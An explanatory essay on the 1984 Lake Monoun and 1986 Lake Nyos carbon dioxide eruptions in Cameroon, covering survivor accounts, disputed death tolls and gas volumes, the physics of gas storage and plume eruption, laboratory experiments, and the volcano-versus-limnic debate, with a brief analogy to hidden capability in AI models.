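# Lake Nyos as a precedent for risk that builds up unnoticed until a trigger releases it

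## What happened at Lakes Monoun and Nyos, and the comparison with hidden risk

Lake Nyos is a crater lake in the highlands of north-west Cameroon, just under 2 km long and 208 m deep. On the night of 21 August 1986, a cloud of carbon dioxide burst from its deep water, ran down the valleys below and killed 1,746 people. The gas had seeped up from the Earth's mantle and collected in the lake over decades or centuries. A smaller burst had killed 37 people two years earlier at Lake Monoun, about 95 km to the south-east. These are the only recorded cases of a limnic eruption, the sudden escape of gas dissolved in the deep water of a lake. The term dates from March 1987, when J. C. Sabroux used it at a conference in Yaoundé on the disaster.

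At Lake Nyos, a danger grew slowly and gave no sign until some minor disturbance released it in one night. Some of the dangers that researchers fear from artificial intelligence, if they are real, would develop in the same way, with an ability or a flaw building up unnoticed until something sets it off. How well the comparison holds depends on the details of what happened in Cameroon.

### The two events

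The gas burst at Lake Monoun happened on 15 August 1984. People nearby heard a loud noise at about 10:30 p.m., and a whitish cloud up to 3 m high spread along the ground from a submerged crater 96 m deep. The deaths seem to have occurred between 3 a.m. and dawn, as people walked into the cloud in a low-lying area. A truck carrying twelve people stalled there because its engine lacked oxygen. Those inside got out and died, but two people sitting on top of the truck survived. Terrorists were suspected at first. *Origin of the lethal gas burst from Lake Monoun, Cameroun* (1987) links the burst to a landslide from the crater's eastern rim into deep water.

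Most of what we know about the night at Nyos comes from survivors. *The 21 August 1986 Lake Nyos Gas Disaster, Cameroon* (Tuttle, Clark and colleagues, 1987), the final report of the American scientific team, gives the following sequence. Heavy rain and thunderstorms passed early in the evening, and by 9:30 the air was calm and cool. People then heard a rumbling that lasted perhaps 15 to 20 seconds. Many near the lake stepped outside, felt warm, smelled rotten eggs or gunpowder, and collapsed, while others never woke. One man on high ground heard bubbling, walked to where he could see better, and saw a white cloud rise from the lake along with a large wave. No survivor in the valley saw a cloud.

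The water washed 25 m up the southern shore, and a fountain of water or froth cleared a rock promontory 80 m high. Survivors woke between 6 and 36 hours later, weak and confused. Many found their lamps out with oil still in them, and their relatives and animals dead. The outside world heard of the disaster on the Saturday, after two helicopter pilots from a Swiss missionary service flew in.

The cloud rose to about 100 m above the crater rim. Because carbon dioxide is about one and a half times as dense as air, it then spilled over the rim and followed the low ground. Folch, Barcons and colleagues (2017), in *High-resolution modelling of atmospheric dispersion of dense gas using TWODEE-2.1*, describe the gas spreading in two stages. It first went west and north-west, towards Cha and Fang. Then, probably because the wind changed direction, it went north-east down the Nyos valley as far as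 Subum, about 10 km from the lake.

Survival depended on height above the valley floor. In Nyos village about 600 people died and 6 survived, while in Upper Nyos all 150 survived. Roughly half of Subum's 800 people died, but every woman and newborn on the upper floor of the maternity dispensary, the only two-storey building there, survived. Elsewhere a man ran uphill and lived, but all the cows died. The village counts are rough because they come from interviews that anthropologists held afterwards, with some loss in translation. Accounts also differ on how far from the lake the gas was lethal. Tuttle and colleagues give 10 km, Folch and colleagues give 20 km, and others give about 25 km.

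Nobody timed the cloud. Burton, Dudhia and colleagues (2017), in *The use of a numerical weather prediction model*, simulated a five-minute release over the real terrain. The gas reached the main villages in about 20 minutes, with a front moving faster than 20 m per second. A simple formula for a heavy fluid spreading beneath a lighter one gives a lower speed:

U = √(g · H · Δρ/ρ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, H the depth of the cloud, and Δρ/ρ the fraction by which its density exceeds that of clean air. For Nyos, the calculated speed is about 12 m per second, ignoring slope and wind. Even at that speed, nobody on foot could have outrun the gas along the valley.

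Carbon dioxide kills partly by displacing oxygen, but it is also toxic. Air that is 10% carbon dioxide still contains about 19% oxygen, against the usual 21%. At about 5% the gas causes heavy breathing and headache, at 10% a person can lose consciousness within ten minutes, and above 15% it kills quickly. Tuttle and colleagues believe that it paralysed the brain centres that control breathing. At lower doses it acts as an anaesthetic, and one elderly woman who collapsed with her hand in a cooking fire did not pull it back.

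Carbon dioxide alone can produce the sensation of smelling rotten eggs, which had led people to suspect volcanic sulphur. Tests on three victims found no sulphur compounds. In *Lake Nyos disaster, Cameroon, 1986*, Baxter, Kapila and Mfonfu (1989) reported that the symptoms of 845 survivors seen in hospital were consistent with exposure to a suffocating gas such as carbon dioxide.

### Which figures rest on measurement

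The death toll at Lake Nyos is less certain than the exact figure of 1,746 suggests. Neighbours buried the bodies quickly, and Tuttle and colleagues could only put the toll between 1,500 and 2,000. *Gas Bursts from Cameroon Crater Lakes* (Sigurdsson, 1988) gives the figure of 1,746, and later accounts repeat it, including *Cameroon's Lake Nyos gas burst* (Rouwet, Tanyileke and Costa, 2016).

Estimates of animal deaths vary more. Tuttle and colleagues give 3,000 cattle, RFI's *'An Invisible Avalanche'* (2026) gives 3,500 animals, and Bang's *Cameroon's 'exploding' lakes* (2022) gives around 8,300 livestock. The estimates may differ partly because some count only cattle and others count all animals.

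Estimates of the gas released from Lake Nyos range from 100,000 tonnes to more than 2 million, mainly because nobody had sampled the deep water before the eruption. The high estimates assume that the lake was full of carbon dioxide beforehand and subtract what remained afterwards. Kling, Clark and colleagues (1987), in *The 1986 Lake Nyos Gas Disaster in Cameroon, West Africa*, calculated that the lake could hold 1.5 km³ of the gas when full and found the bottom water still about 20% full in January 1987. Tuttle and colleagues used the same method with a preliminary reading of 30%. Kusakabe and Ohsumi (1987), in *Carbon Dioxide Gas Bursts from Lake Nyos, Cameroon*, also assumed a full lake but got about half as much.

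Folch and colleagues estimated the size of the release from the deaths it caused. They simulated 62 versions of the release and compared each with the share of people reported dead at 53 places. They also cite a much lower estimate from *Six years of change in Lake Nyos, Cameroon* (Evans, White and colleagues, 1994). The tonnages for Kling and for Kusakabe in the table were converted from volume at about 2 million tonnes per cubic kilometre.

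| Source | Carbon dioxide released | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kling and colleagues | up to 1.2 km³, about 2.4 million tonnes | lake assumed full before, 20% left after |
| Tuttle and colleagues | about 1.0 km³, 1.95 million tonnes | lake assumed full before, 30% left after |
| Kusakabe and Ohsumi | at most 0.63 km³, about 1.2 million tonnes | lake assumed full before, 20% left after |
| Folch and colleagues | 0.86 million tonnes | simulation that best matched the deaths |
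| Evans and colleagues | 0.29 million tonnes | study of the lake over the six years after 1986 |

Only one direct measurement supports the high figures, and it is of the gas that stayed in the lake. Pilots and villagers also saw that the water level had dropped by about a metre, which fits a loss of roughly 1 km³ of gas. But a surge 6 m high had gone over the natural spillway at the northern end, which must have lowered the lake too.

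The deaths set only a weak lower limit on the amount of gas released. Tuttle and colleagues estimated that filling the area where people died with pure carbon dioxide would have taken 0.9 km³. Since a concentration of 10% is enough to kill, a tenth of that volume, or under 200,000 tonnes, could have caused the same deaths. Sigurdsson, who estimated the actual cloud at 1.94 million tonnes, likewise found that the deaths required about a tenth of the gas the lakes could have yielded.

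The simulations don't settle how much gas escaped either. The best run by Folch and colleagues missed the reported share of deaths by about 35 percentage points on average. It also assumed the gas escaped over three hours, whereas Burton and colleagues got a plausible path for the gas with a five-minute release. The total could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand tonnes to about two million.

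### Why some lakes do not mix

Such a store of gas could not form in most lakes. When the surface water cools, in a cold season or on a cold night, it becomes denser and sinks, and deeper water rises to replace it. Any gas in the deeper water then escapes harmlessly into the air. In a meromictic lake, however, the deep and surface waters do not mix for years, decades or centuries.

The deep water of Lake Nyos is heavy with dissolved minerals and carbon dioxide, and the surface water never gets cold enough to sink through it. The deep water stays down much as syrup stays at the bottom of a glass of water when the top is gently stirred. Kling, Evans and Tanyileke (2015), in *The comparative limnology of Lakes Nyos and Monoun, Cameroon*, report that the surface temperature varies by only 6 to 7 °C over the year. Before engineers began to remove the gas, only the top 40 to 50 m of Nyos mixed.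 Kling and colleagues suggest that this weak mixing may best explain why such lakes are so rare.

Pressure keeps the gas in solution. GeoLog's *From under Lake Nyos*, a blog article for the fortieth anniversary, compares the lake to an unopened bottle of soda. The comparison is good, except that a lake has no cap. Only the weight of the water above keeps the gas dissolved, so when deep water rises for any reason, the pressure on it drops, as it does when a bottle is opened.

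### Five features

The pattern can be described loosely as a danger that builds slowly and gives no sign until a small accident releases it. That description fits avalanches and bank runs as well as lakes, and it would fit almost any fear about AI. Five features make the comparison specific enough that it could be shown wrong.

The first is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates and could be released. At Nyos this was dissolved carbon dioxide, which groundwater carried into the bottom of the lake. The amount of new gas that enters each year is called the recharge. Because of the stock, the harm bears no relation to the size of the disturbance. The same rockfall into a lake without gas would only have made a splash.

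The next element is concealment, meaning whatever keeps the people at risk from noticing the stock. Tuttle and colleagues found no change in the lake that might have served as a warning. The upper water is dilute and changes with the seasons, as in other deep tropical crater lakes. George Kling, later a member of the American team, had sampled the surface in May 1985 and found little dissolved in it. But the gas went unnoticed largely because nobody had brought up water from the bottom. After the eruption, when perhaps most of the gas was gone, water the team raised from a depth of only 5 m still fizzed. A sample of deep water would have revealed the gas, so a comparison with AI has to distinguish this kind of ignorance from a danger that stays hidden even from people who look for it.

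A threshold is the accumulated amount at which release needs no outside trigger. In a lake, this is 100% saturation, when bubbles can form on their own. Saturation is the total pressure of the dissolved gas divided by the total pressure at that depth. At the bottom of Nyos, the total pressure is about 21 atmospheres. The high estimates of the amount of gas are based on the assumption that Nyos had come close to 100% saturation in August 1986, but nobody observed this.

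The trigger is the disturbance that starts the release, and it is often small compared with what it releases. Kling and colleagues show that the size needed depends on how close the deep water is to saturation. The water must rise far enough for the pressure on it to drop and bubbles to form, and the distance required shrinks towards zero as saturation nears 100%. Water at 200 m must rise roughly 100 m at half saturation, 20 m at 90%, and 2 m at 99%. Near saturation, wind, rain or a few falling rocks might be enough. The trigger at Nyos is still uncertain. Bang attributes the release to a landslide, RFI reports a minor earthquake, and GeoLog does not settle on a cause. The lack of an obvious cause suggests that the trigger was small, but this is weak evidence because a larger one might also have left few traces.

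The last feature is a self-feeding release, in which each part that escapes causes more to follow. Kusakabe and Ohsumi describe how, in a lake, rising bubbles drag some of the surrounding water up with them. As that water rises, the pressure on it falls and it gives off bubbles of its own. Without this process, a disturbance would release only the gas in the water it moved directly.

The comparison with AI combines separate work on lakes and on AI models. The stock might be latent capability, meaning things a model can do that ordinary use or testing has not shown, or it might be old software flaws that nobody has found yet. A better prompt or a new tool could then be the trigger, as the falling rocks were in the lake. Some AI cases will have only one or two of the five features. For instance, an ability that went unnoticed because nobody tested for it may have no threshold, and its discovery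 may set off nothing further. That would still be a surprise, and perhaps a dangerous one, but it would lack the step that let a small disturbance release so much of Lake Nyos's gas in one night.

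## How a lake stores gas and how it erupts: theory and laboratory experiments

Springs at the bottom of Lake Nyos bring in groundwater rich in dissolved carbon dioxide. Some gas may also enter as free bubbles, but nobody has demonstrated this, according to Zhang and Kling's 2006 review of the physics, *Dynamics of Lake Eruptions and Possible Ocean Eruptions*.

### How the gas stays down

Water becomes denser when carbon dioxide dissolves in it, because the gas adds proportionally more mass than volume. In solution, 44 g of carbon dioxide takes up only about 32 cubic centimetres, the same space as 32 g of water. A solution of 1% carbon dioxide by weight is about 0.3% denser than pure water. Water saturated with the gas at the bottom of Nyos would have a density of about 1,005 kg per cubic metre, against 997 for pure water at the same temperature. Zhang and Kling point out that this small difference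 could keep a lake layered even without differences in salt or temperature.

The springs at Nyos also bring salt, which makes the water heavier still, and heat, which makes it lighter, but the salt and gas together have a larger effect than the heat. Wüest, Issa and colleagues (2022), in *The entire lifetime of a distinct double-diffusive staircase in crater Lake Nyos*, report that the inflowing water is denser than the deep water already there and that this inflow maintained the layering.

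The gas therefore became harder to notice as it built up, at least until it came close to saturation. As more gas dissolved, the deep water grew heavier, and wind or a cold night was less able to stir it up to where the gas would escape or somebody might notice it. A cracked barrel, by contrast, leaks faster as it fills, which gives some warning.

In still water, gas can move upward only by diffusion, the slow spreading of molecules from where they are crowded to where they are few. Zenit and Rodríguez-Rodríguez (2018), in *The fluid mechanics of bubbly drinks*, estimate how long a still liquid would take to lose its gas in this way:

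t ≈ H²/D

Here H is the depth of the liquid and D is the diffusivity of carbon dioxide in water, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ m² per second. A glass filled to 10 cm would need about 1,400 hours, or two months. Because the time grows with the square of the depth, a layer 1 m thick would need about 16 years and one 100 m thick about 160,000 years. No lake is perfectly still, so the actual times are shorter, but springs that add gas every year can easily supply it faster than diffusion removes it.

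Another process can stir the layers from within. Heat spreads through water much faster than salt does, so where warm, salty water lies under cooler, fresher water, the boundary can break up into a stack of thin, well-mixed layers. In *Double-diffusive convection in Lake Nyos, Cameroon*, Schmid, Dinkel and colleagues (2004) report finding 26 such layers between 53 and 74 m in December 2002, each 0.2 to 2.1 m thick. They carried up a negligible amount of carbon dioxide compared with what the springs supplied, but the stirring was weakening the lake's layering at that depth, and the researchers could not rule out that a similar episode set off the 1986 eruption. In *An overview of the structure, hazards, and methods of investigation*, Tassi and Rouwet (2014) note that such steps can weaken the layering locally without necessarily weakening the overall boundary between deep and shallow water.

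### How much gas the deep water can hold

Henry's law states that the amount of gas a liquid can hold in solution is proportional to the pressure of that gas:

C = k · p

C is the concentration at saturation, p the pressure of the gas, and k a constant that depends on the gas and the temperature. At 25 °C, close to the temperature at the bottom of Nyos, water can hold about 1.5 g of carbon dioxide per litre for each bar of pressure. One bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level.

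The pressure at the lake bottom is the pressure of the air plus the weight of the water above. Nyos lies in the highlands, where the air pressure is only about 0.88 bar. At 208 m the sum is:

P = 0.88 bar + (1,000 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 208 m) ≈ 0.88 + 20.4 ≈ 21.3 bar

Multiplying by 1.5 gives 32 g of carbon dioxide per litre. Zhang and Kling used measured solubilities and give 3.1% by weight, or about 31 g per litre. At the surface, under 0.88 bar, that much carbon dioxide fills about 20 litres. A little over 1 g would stay dissolved, so each litre of saturated bottom water could release around 19 litres of gas.

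Champagne, bottled at about 6 atmospheres, holds 11 g of carbon dioxide per litre, and beer holds 5 to 6 g. Bottom water saturated with the gas would hold nearly three times as much per litre as champagne.

The real water at Nyos would begin to bubble with less than 31 g of carbon dioxide in it, because other gases are dissolved there too, and saturation is defined by the total pressure of the dissolved gases, not their quantity. In January 2003 methane made up only about 1.8% of the dissolved gas but supplied up to 27% of the gas pressure at the bottom, because water holds so little methane at a given pressure. Somebody who knew only how many tonnes of gas a lake held could therefore badly misjudge how close it was to erupting. *No increasing risk of a limnic eruption at Lake Kivu* uses the same reasoning for a much larger lake in East Africa, converting measured concentrations into pressures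 before assessing the danger.

### What happens when deep water rises

When something pushes deep water upward, the water keeps nearly the same gas pressure, while the pressure of the water above it drops by about 1 bar for every 10 m it rises. Researchers can therefore use measured gas pressures to work out how far the water would have to rise to reach saturation.

In 2001, before engineers began to remove the gas on a regular basis, the gas pressure at 206 m was 15.4 bar. The total pressure at that depth is 21.1 bar, so the water was 73% saturated. It would have reached 100% at a depth of:

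h = (15.4 − 0.88) / 0.0981 ≈ 148 m

Each metre of water adds 0.0981 bar of pressure. At that rate, the water would have had to rise 58 m. In 1990, when the gas pressure at the same depth was 10.6 bar, it would have had to rise 107 m, so eleven years of inflow had nearly halved the distance.

Until bubbles form, the lifted water is heavier than the water around it, so it sinks back if the push stops. Zhang and Kling list landslides, waves inside the lake, sinking cold water, earthquakes and volcanic injections among the possible triggers, but which of them acted in 1984 and 1986 is still disputed. Schmid, Lorke and colleagues (2003) note that if the water just under the boundary had been near saturation, a tilting of the lake's layers could have been enough to start a self-amplifying plume.

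Bubbles do not always form as soon as water passes saturation. In a bottle or glass, they grow from tiny pockets of gas in scratches or stray fibres, and starting one without such a pocket takes far more excess gas than a drink normally contains. This is why a beer opened gently stays fairly quiet. Zhang and Kling describe a bar trick in which tapping cigarette ash into a beer makes it foam out of the bottle, because the ash gives bubbles a place to start. They expect particles in lake water to do the same, but nobody has measured how many bubbles form in a given volume. Release without a push therefore becomes possible at 100% saturation, but a lake could in principle go somewhat past that point before anything happened.

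Once a bubble forms, it grows quickly. Zhang and Kling calculate that in water saturated at the lake bottom, a bubble passing a depth of 150 m would grow to a radius of half a millimetre within ten seconds. Nearer the surface, the radius would often grow by more than a millimetre every second.

Dissolved gas adds weight to the deep water over many years, but a small volume of bubbles is enough to cancel that weight and overturn the layering. If bubbles make up 1% of the volume, the density of gas-saturated bottom water falls from 1,005 to 995 kg per cubic metre, lower than that of bubble-free water at any depth in the lake. At bottom pressure, this requires only a little over 1% of the dissolved gas to come out of solution.

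### The rising plume

The bubbly water now rises on its own, and the release begins to sustain itself. The mixture gets lighter and speeds up as it climbs, and deep water flows in from the sides to replace it.

How fast the mixture leaves the lake depends mainly on how much gas comes out on the way. Zhang published a simple model in 1996, which treats the mixture as a single fluid that exchanges no water with its surroundings and whose gas and liquid stay in balance. The energy from the expanding gas, minus the energy needed to lift the water, gives the speed:

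½u² ≈ (λP₀/ρ) · [ln(P₀/P) − 1 + P/P₀]

Here u is the speed, P₀ the pressure at which bubbles first form, P the pressure at the surface and ρ the density of water. The solubility coefficient λ is the ratio of the gas's concentration in the water to its concentration in the bubbles, about 0.87 for carbon dioxide at 23 °C. For an eruption that starts at the bottom of Nyos, the calculated speed is 91 m per second, or 71 m per second after allowing for the share of the pressure that comes from methane and other gases.

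Both speeds are too high. Erosion along the shore and the positions of dead animals suggest that the column at Nyos rose 80 to 120 m above the lake, and reaching 120 m requires only about 48 m per second. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because the simple model ignores water drawn in from the plume's sides. Zhang and Kling therefore adapted an engineering model of bubble plumes, in which the plume takes in water in proportion to its speed and circumference. In this model, a plume with a starting radius of 100 m leaves the surface at about 45 m per second.

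The match with the field estimate is less convincing because the calculated speed depends heavily on the starting radius, and the choice of 100 m rests only on how localised the eruption appeared to be. A narrower plume draws in more water for its size and comes out more slowly. Zhang and Kling also assume that the water drawn in releases no gas, so they regard 45 m per second as a likely minimum and place the true speed between the results of the two models.

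In *Turbulent bubble plumes and CO2-driven lake eruptions*, Woods and Phillips (1999) describe the water that a bubble plume draws in as its main source of gas. They used electrolysis to make small bubble plumes in a tank and measured how fast the plumes drew in the surrounding liquid. They then put that rate into a model of a lake rich in carbon dioxide. In the model, the plume reaches the surface and erupts if the lake holds enough gas or if enough bubbles enter at the bottom. The flow of carbon dioxide at the surface may then be 10,000 to 100,000 times the flow at the base.

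This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a limnic eruption can be far larger than its trigger. Nearly all of the gas comes from water the trigger did not disturb. But this amplification works only if the surrounding water is rich in gas. In a lake with one small pocket of saturated water and little gas elsewhere, the plume would become diluted and stop. A large stock therefore sustains its own release only if the rest of it is close enough to release for the part already escaping to set it off.

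The same process eventually ends the eruption. As the plume rises, water elsewhere in the lake sinks to replace it. Woods and Phillips show that this return flow lowers the gas content at every depth above the point where the plume began. Water with too little gas forms too few bubbles to rise far, so an eruption can stop while a good deal of gas remains in the lake.

Near the top of the plume, the films of water between the bubbles break, and the mixture changes from water full of bubbles into gas carrying droplets. The larger drops fall nearby, and the finer ones travel on as mist. A column leaving the lake at 45 m per second would rise about 100 m on average. The heavy gas then falls back and spreads along the ground. Zhang named this an "ambioructic flow", from "ambient" and "eruct", because it moves like a volcano's hot ash flow but stays at ordinary temperature.

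The speed of an eruption also depends on the kind of gas, because the energy released is proportional to the gas's solubility coefficient. The coefficient for carbon dioxide is 26 times that of methane and 45 times that of air, so water charged with methane at the same pressure would erupt much more weakly. Zhang and Kling conclude that a violent eruption requires a deep lake, a continuing supply of gas at the bottom, a very soluble gas, surface and bottom water that rarely mix, and a gas that makes water denser when it dissolves. A lake only 10 m deep, for example, could not store enough gas however long the springs ran.

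### Eruptions in the laboratory

After the 1986 disaster, some scientists argued that a volcano must have erupted through the lake, partly because the event was so violent. Those who blamed gas stored in the lake often called the event a "lake overturn", which sounded gentle. Zhang suggests on the University of Michigan web page *CO2-driven lake eruptions* that this term delayed acceptance of their explanation. It was unclear whether carbon dioxide coming out of cold water could drive an explosion, and Zhang and others began testing this in 1991.

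Zhang, Sturtevant and Stolper (1997), in *Dynamics of gas-driven eruptions*, used a glass tube 25 mm wide that opened upward into a large tank, with a sheet of aluminium separating the tube from the tank. They partly filled the tube with water containing up to 1% carbon dioxide by weight, at pressures of up to 7.35 bar, and pumped most of the air out of the tank. When a blade driven by compressed air cut the sheet, the pressure on the water fell within about 10 milliseconds, and a camera recorded what followed at up to 4,000 frames per second.

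If the pressure fell by only a factor of two, the gas escaped quietly, with a few bubbles at most. After a large drop, bubbles appeared throughout the water at almost the same moment, usually within 7 milliseconds. The top of the water column then shot upward at a roughly constant acceleration, between 0.16 and about 200 times that of gravity, depending on the run. *Observations of Explosive Exsolution in Liquids* reports speeds of up to 14 m per second. The bubbles grew faster than a single bubble would in still liquid.

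Zhang and colleagues found a fairly sharp threshold at a starting pressure about 50 times the pressure in the tank. The tube lost hardly any water below that ratio and threw out a substantial share above it. Water thickened with a polymer erupted at a ratio of only about 20. Accelerations from nearly identical starting conditions differed by a factor of about 1.8, perhaps because of chance differences in where and when bubbles formed.

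A group in Bristol produced the excess gas by a chemical reaction instead of a drop in pressure. Mader, Zhang and colleagues (1994) first reported the two kinds of experiment together, and *Dynamics of explosive degassing of magma* (1996) describes the chemical one more fully. An injector with 96 holes sat inside a 37 mm wide glass tube filled with hydrochloric acid. When the holes opened, jets of potassium carbonate solution shot into the acid and reacted to form carbon dioxide, in theory up to 455 times as much as the water could hold at ordinary pressure.

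After a delay of a few milliseconds, the mixture exploded upward. Its acceleration increased until the chemicals ran out, peaking at around 150 times gravity, with speeds of about 15 m per second. The peak acceleration was proportional to the theoretical excess of gas. Acceleration was constant in the other experiment, and the difference seems to be due to mixing. The rising foam stretched and stirred the liquids, which brought fresh acid and carbonate together and produced more gas. This release also feeds on itself, but through chemistry and stirring rather than falling pressure.

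Together the experiments showed that dissolved carbon dioxide can throw cold water violently upward without volcanic heat. Their figures cannot be applied to a lake. As water rises from the bottom of Nyos to the surface, its pressure falls from 21.3 bar to 0.88 bar, a factor of about 24. If the threshold of 50 for plain water in the tube also held for the lake, Nyos could never have erupted.

The comparison does not hold because the tube and the lake work differently. In the tube, all the water loses pressure at once, and the rigid glass forces the expanding foam upward. In a lake, which has no such walls, only the water that rises loses pressure, and it keeps rising because it is lighter than the water around it. Zhang and Kling add that nobody has worked out scaling rules for bubbly liquids that lose gas this fast, so there is no accepted way to convert an acceleration measured in a narrow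 tube into one for a lake 2 km long. They think the experiments most resemble the pipes that engineers later used to remove gas from the lakes.

A bottle of beer comes closer in one respect, because a plume can rise freely inside it. Rodríguez-Rodríguez, Casado-Chacón and Fuster (2014), in *Physics of beer tapping*, studied the prank of hitting the top of someone's open bottle to make it foam over. They used a laser to make a single bubble in the beer, then dropped a 90 g brass weight onto the bottle from 25 mm and filmed the bubble. The blow sent pressure waves through the beer, which broke the bubble into roughly a million fragments, by their estimate. The cloud of fragments grew quickly for about 10 milliseconds, until it had used up the gas nearby. It then began to rise, which kept bringing it into contact with fresh beer.

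From then on the width of the cloud increased with the square of time, and its speed stayed nearly constant. A blob of warm water rising through cold water slows down as it mixes, but the beer plume kept its speed because it kept producing new gas. Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues also started clouds with a strong laser pulse instead of a blow, and these grew and rose in the same way. If lake plumes behave like this, observers could learn little from the course of an eruption about what started it.

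The beer differs from the lake, however, because all of it is supersaturated once the bottle is open, and the pressure changes by only about 1% over 10 cm of depth. The plume grows as it moves into this supersaturated liquid. In a lake below saturation, the plume has to lift water before that water releases any gas. A small disturbance should therefore be less likely to set off a lake than an opened beer.

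### Mixing near the bottom

Mott and Woods (2010), in *A model of overturn of CO2 laden lakes triggered by bottom mixing*, calculated when a disturbance makes a lake overturn and when it doesn't. Their model lake is saturated with CO2 at the bed and less saturated with height. A disturbance such as a landslide or turbulence from a seiche, a slow sloshing of the whole lake after strong wind, stirs the lowest few metres. This lifts some of the bed water slightly, so it becomes supersaturated and forms bubbles, and a cloud of mixed water begins to rise.

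For any given distribution of gas, a cloud above a critical size rises to the surface and releases carbon dioxide into the air. A smaller cloud stops partway up and spreads sideways, probably because it is diluted more. It has more surface for its volume, so it takes in proportionally more of the surrounding water, which contains less gas. The same happens to a narrow plume in Zhang and Kling's model.

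An eruption therefore requires a large enough disturbance as well as enough stored gas. Many small disturbances could each lift some deep water and then die out, and people on the shore would probably see nothing. A long record without eruptions would then be poor evidence that the lake was safe, because it might only mean that no disturbance had yet been large enough.

Mott and Woods also produced a chain reaction in a tank. As Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues describe it, they placed a shallow layer of fresh water over a deeper layer of lemonade saturated with carbon dioxide, then let grains of salt run down along the bottom. The salt stirred only the lowest liquid, much as a landslide would, and this set off the rest. The experiment has the same limitation as the model because both start with a saturated deep layer. We can't use either to estimate how large a landslide Lake Nyos would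 have needed in August 1986, because nobody knows how close its bottom water was to saturation that night.

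## The field investigations: what caused the eruptions and why nobody expected them

The experiments and models show that gas stored in a lake can erupt, but they can't establish that this happened at Nyos, and scientists at first disagreed about whether it had. An American team landed in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, on 27 August 1986, and an Italian team reached the disaster area a day later. In March 1987 the government brought about a hundred scientists and other experts to Yaoundé to establish the cause. Fomine (2011), in *The Strange Lake Nyos CO2 Gas Disaster*, calls the debate "acrimonious" and reports that it ended with the experts split into two camps.

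### Volcano or stored gas

One camp, led by the famous French volcanologist Haroun Tazieff and G. E. Sigvaldason, held that a volcano had erupted through the lake. They proposed a phreatic eruption, in which underground heat suddenly turns water into steam that blasts its way out without bringing up fresh lava. The Italian team's report, *The gas cloud of Lake Nyos (Cameroon, 1986)* (1989), also blames a phreatic explosion beneath the lake bed. In *Wat weten we 35 jaar na dato over de oorzaak* (2021), a soil scientist who was doing fieldwork in the area at the time recalls the controversy as one between Tazieff's French delegation and an American one under John Lockwood.

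This was a reasonable first guess. The release was violent and seemed to come from one part of the lake. The water had turned from blue to rusty red, and survivors spoke of warmth and a smell of gunpowder. Some had what looked like burns, and a few villagers reported hot water in the stream that drains the lake.

There was also a precedent at Dieng volcano, on Java, where carbon dioxide released with a phreatic eruption killed 142 people in February 1979. *Origin of carbon dioxide emanation from the 1979 Dieng eruption, Indonesia* (1989) applies that case to Nyos. The gas at Dieng was nearly pure carbon dioxide, and its carbon isotopes closely matched those at Nyos. Tazieff had co-written a 1982 paper, cited by Kling and colleagues, on lethal carbon dioxide flowing into low ground. A volcanologist who came to Nyos in 1986 therefore knew of one way, involving an eruption, that carbon dioxide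 could kill many people.

The other camp argued that the gas had collected in the deep water over many years and escaped without a volcanic trigger. Supporters of this limnic hypothesis included Kling, Lockwood and the rest of the American team, as well as Haraldur Sigurdsson, who had investigated Lake Monoun. According to Fomine, scientists from Cameroon, Britain, Israel, Japan and Switzerland also supported it.

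Some of the most striking laboratory results could not settle how the gas had left the lake, because both hypotheses held that it originally came from magma. Carbon from the gas gave a radiocarbon age of more than 35,000 years, and the ratio of helium-3 to helium-4 in the deep water was six times that of air. Both results point to magma and rule out rotting plants as the main source.

Temperature was more useful evidence. When lava and gas entered the crater lake of Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of St Vincent, the water reached 82 °C. At Nyos in early September 1986, the bottom water was no warmer than in other tropical lakes at a similar altitude and latitude. Kling and colleagues used the fastest cooling known in tropical lakes to calculate that Nyos could have cooled by only about 0.5 °C in the 12 days before their readings. They could not confirm the report of a hot stream.

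The chemistry supported the same conclusion. In gas from similar magmas in Iceland and Hawaii, the ratio of carbon dioxide to sulphur by weight is typically less than 100. Tuttle and colleagues found a ratio of more than 10,000 in the bottom water of Nyos, which also contained little chlorine and almost no fluoride.

The lake bed also showed no clear sign of recent volcanic activity. A mud sample from the bottom contained feldspar, quartz, biotite and kaolinite, but no fresh volcanic material. Four depth-sounding profiles across the lake showed no crater, although there could still have been a vent in one of the underwater cliffs. The water was clear below 10 m. Fine clay sinks about 2 m a day in still water, so mud thrown up by an explosion at 208 m would still have been suspended two weeks later.

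The cool, clear water is the best evidence against a phreatic eruption. The absence of fresh lava doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because a phreatic eruption wouldn't bring up any either. The low sulphur is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gas at Dieng contained only small amounts of sulphur compounds.

The limnic hypothesis could also explain most of the evidence that had suggested a volcano. The red colour was rust, which showed that deep water containing dissolved iron had risen to the surface and met oxygen. Most of the apparent burns were pressure sores on people who had lain unconscious for hours, and a few were real burns from cooking fires and other heat sources. The doctors found none of the singed hair or damaged clothing that a blast of hot gas would have left. The violence of the event was the hardest thing to explain until the laboratory eruptions of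 the 1990s.

Kerr (1987) reported in *Lake Nyos was rigged for disaster* that evidence was mounting against a volcanic trigger, but agreement took longer. Pratt (2014), in *Benchmarks*, dates it to two meetings in France in 1990 and 1992. By then the deep water was visibly refilling with carbon dioxide, which Eos treats as the turning point. The refilling showed that the lake gathers gas without a volcanic eruption, so a volcano was not needed to explain where the gas had come from, though this could not prove what had happened in August 1986.

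### Sediment that had moved after all

The claim that the sediment was undisturbed has held up less well. About six months after the disaster, researchers took a 1 m core from the mud at the centre of the lake. *Evidence of "Lake Nyos-type" behavior in the geological record* (Mouhamed, Rouwet and colleagues, 2023) reviews what later work found in it. Two radioactive isotopes, caesium-137 and lead-210, were spread evenly along the whole core, which shows that something had thoroughly mixed the top metre of mud. In mud that has settled quietly, lead-210 declines with depth as it decays, and caesium-137, which comes mostly from nuclear tests since the 1950s, appears only in the upper layers.

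A seismic survey in 1991 then found a layer 4 m thick at the deepest part of the lake. It appeared to be a turbidite, the deposit left when a slurry of sediment runs down an underwater slope and spreads out at the bottom. Mouhamed and colleagues link both findings to the 1986 eruption and infer that a large mass of sediment slid down.

The American soundings could easily have missed this, because a turbidite leaves a flat floor, which is what they recorded. Four metres of new mud might even have covered a small vent. The clear water is harder to explain, since a slide of that size should have left fine clay suspended in the lake for weeks. The slide may have happened at another time, because the caesium shows only that the mixing came after the 1950s, and the survey was done five years after the eruption.

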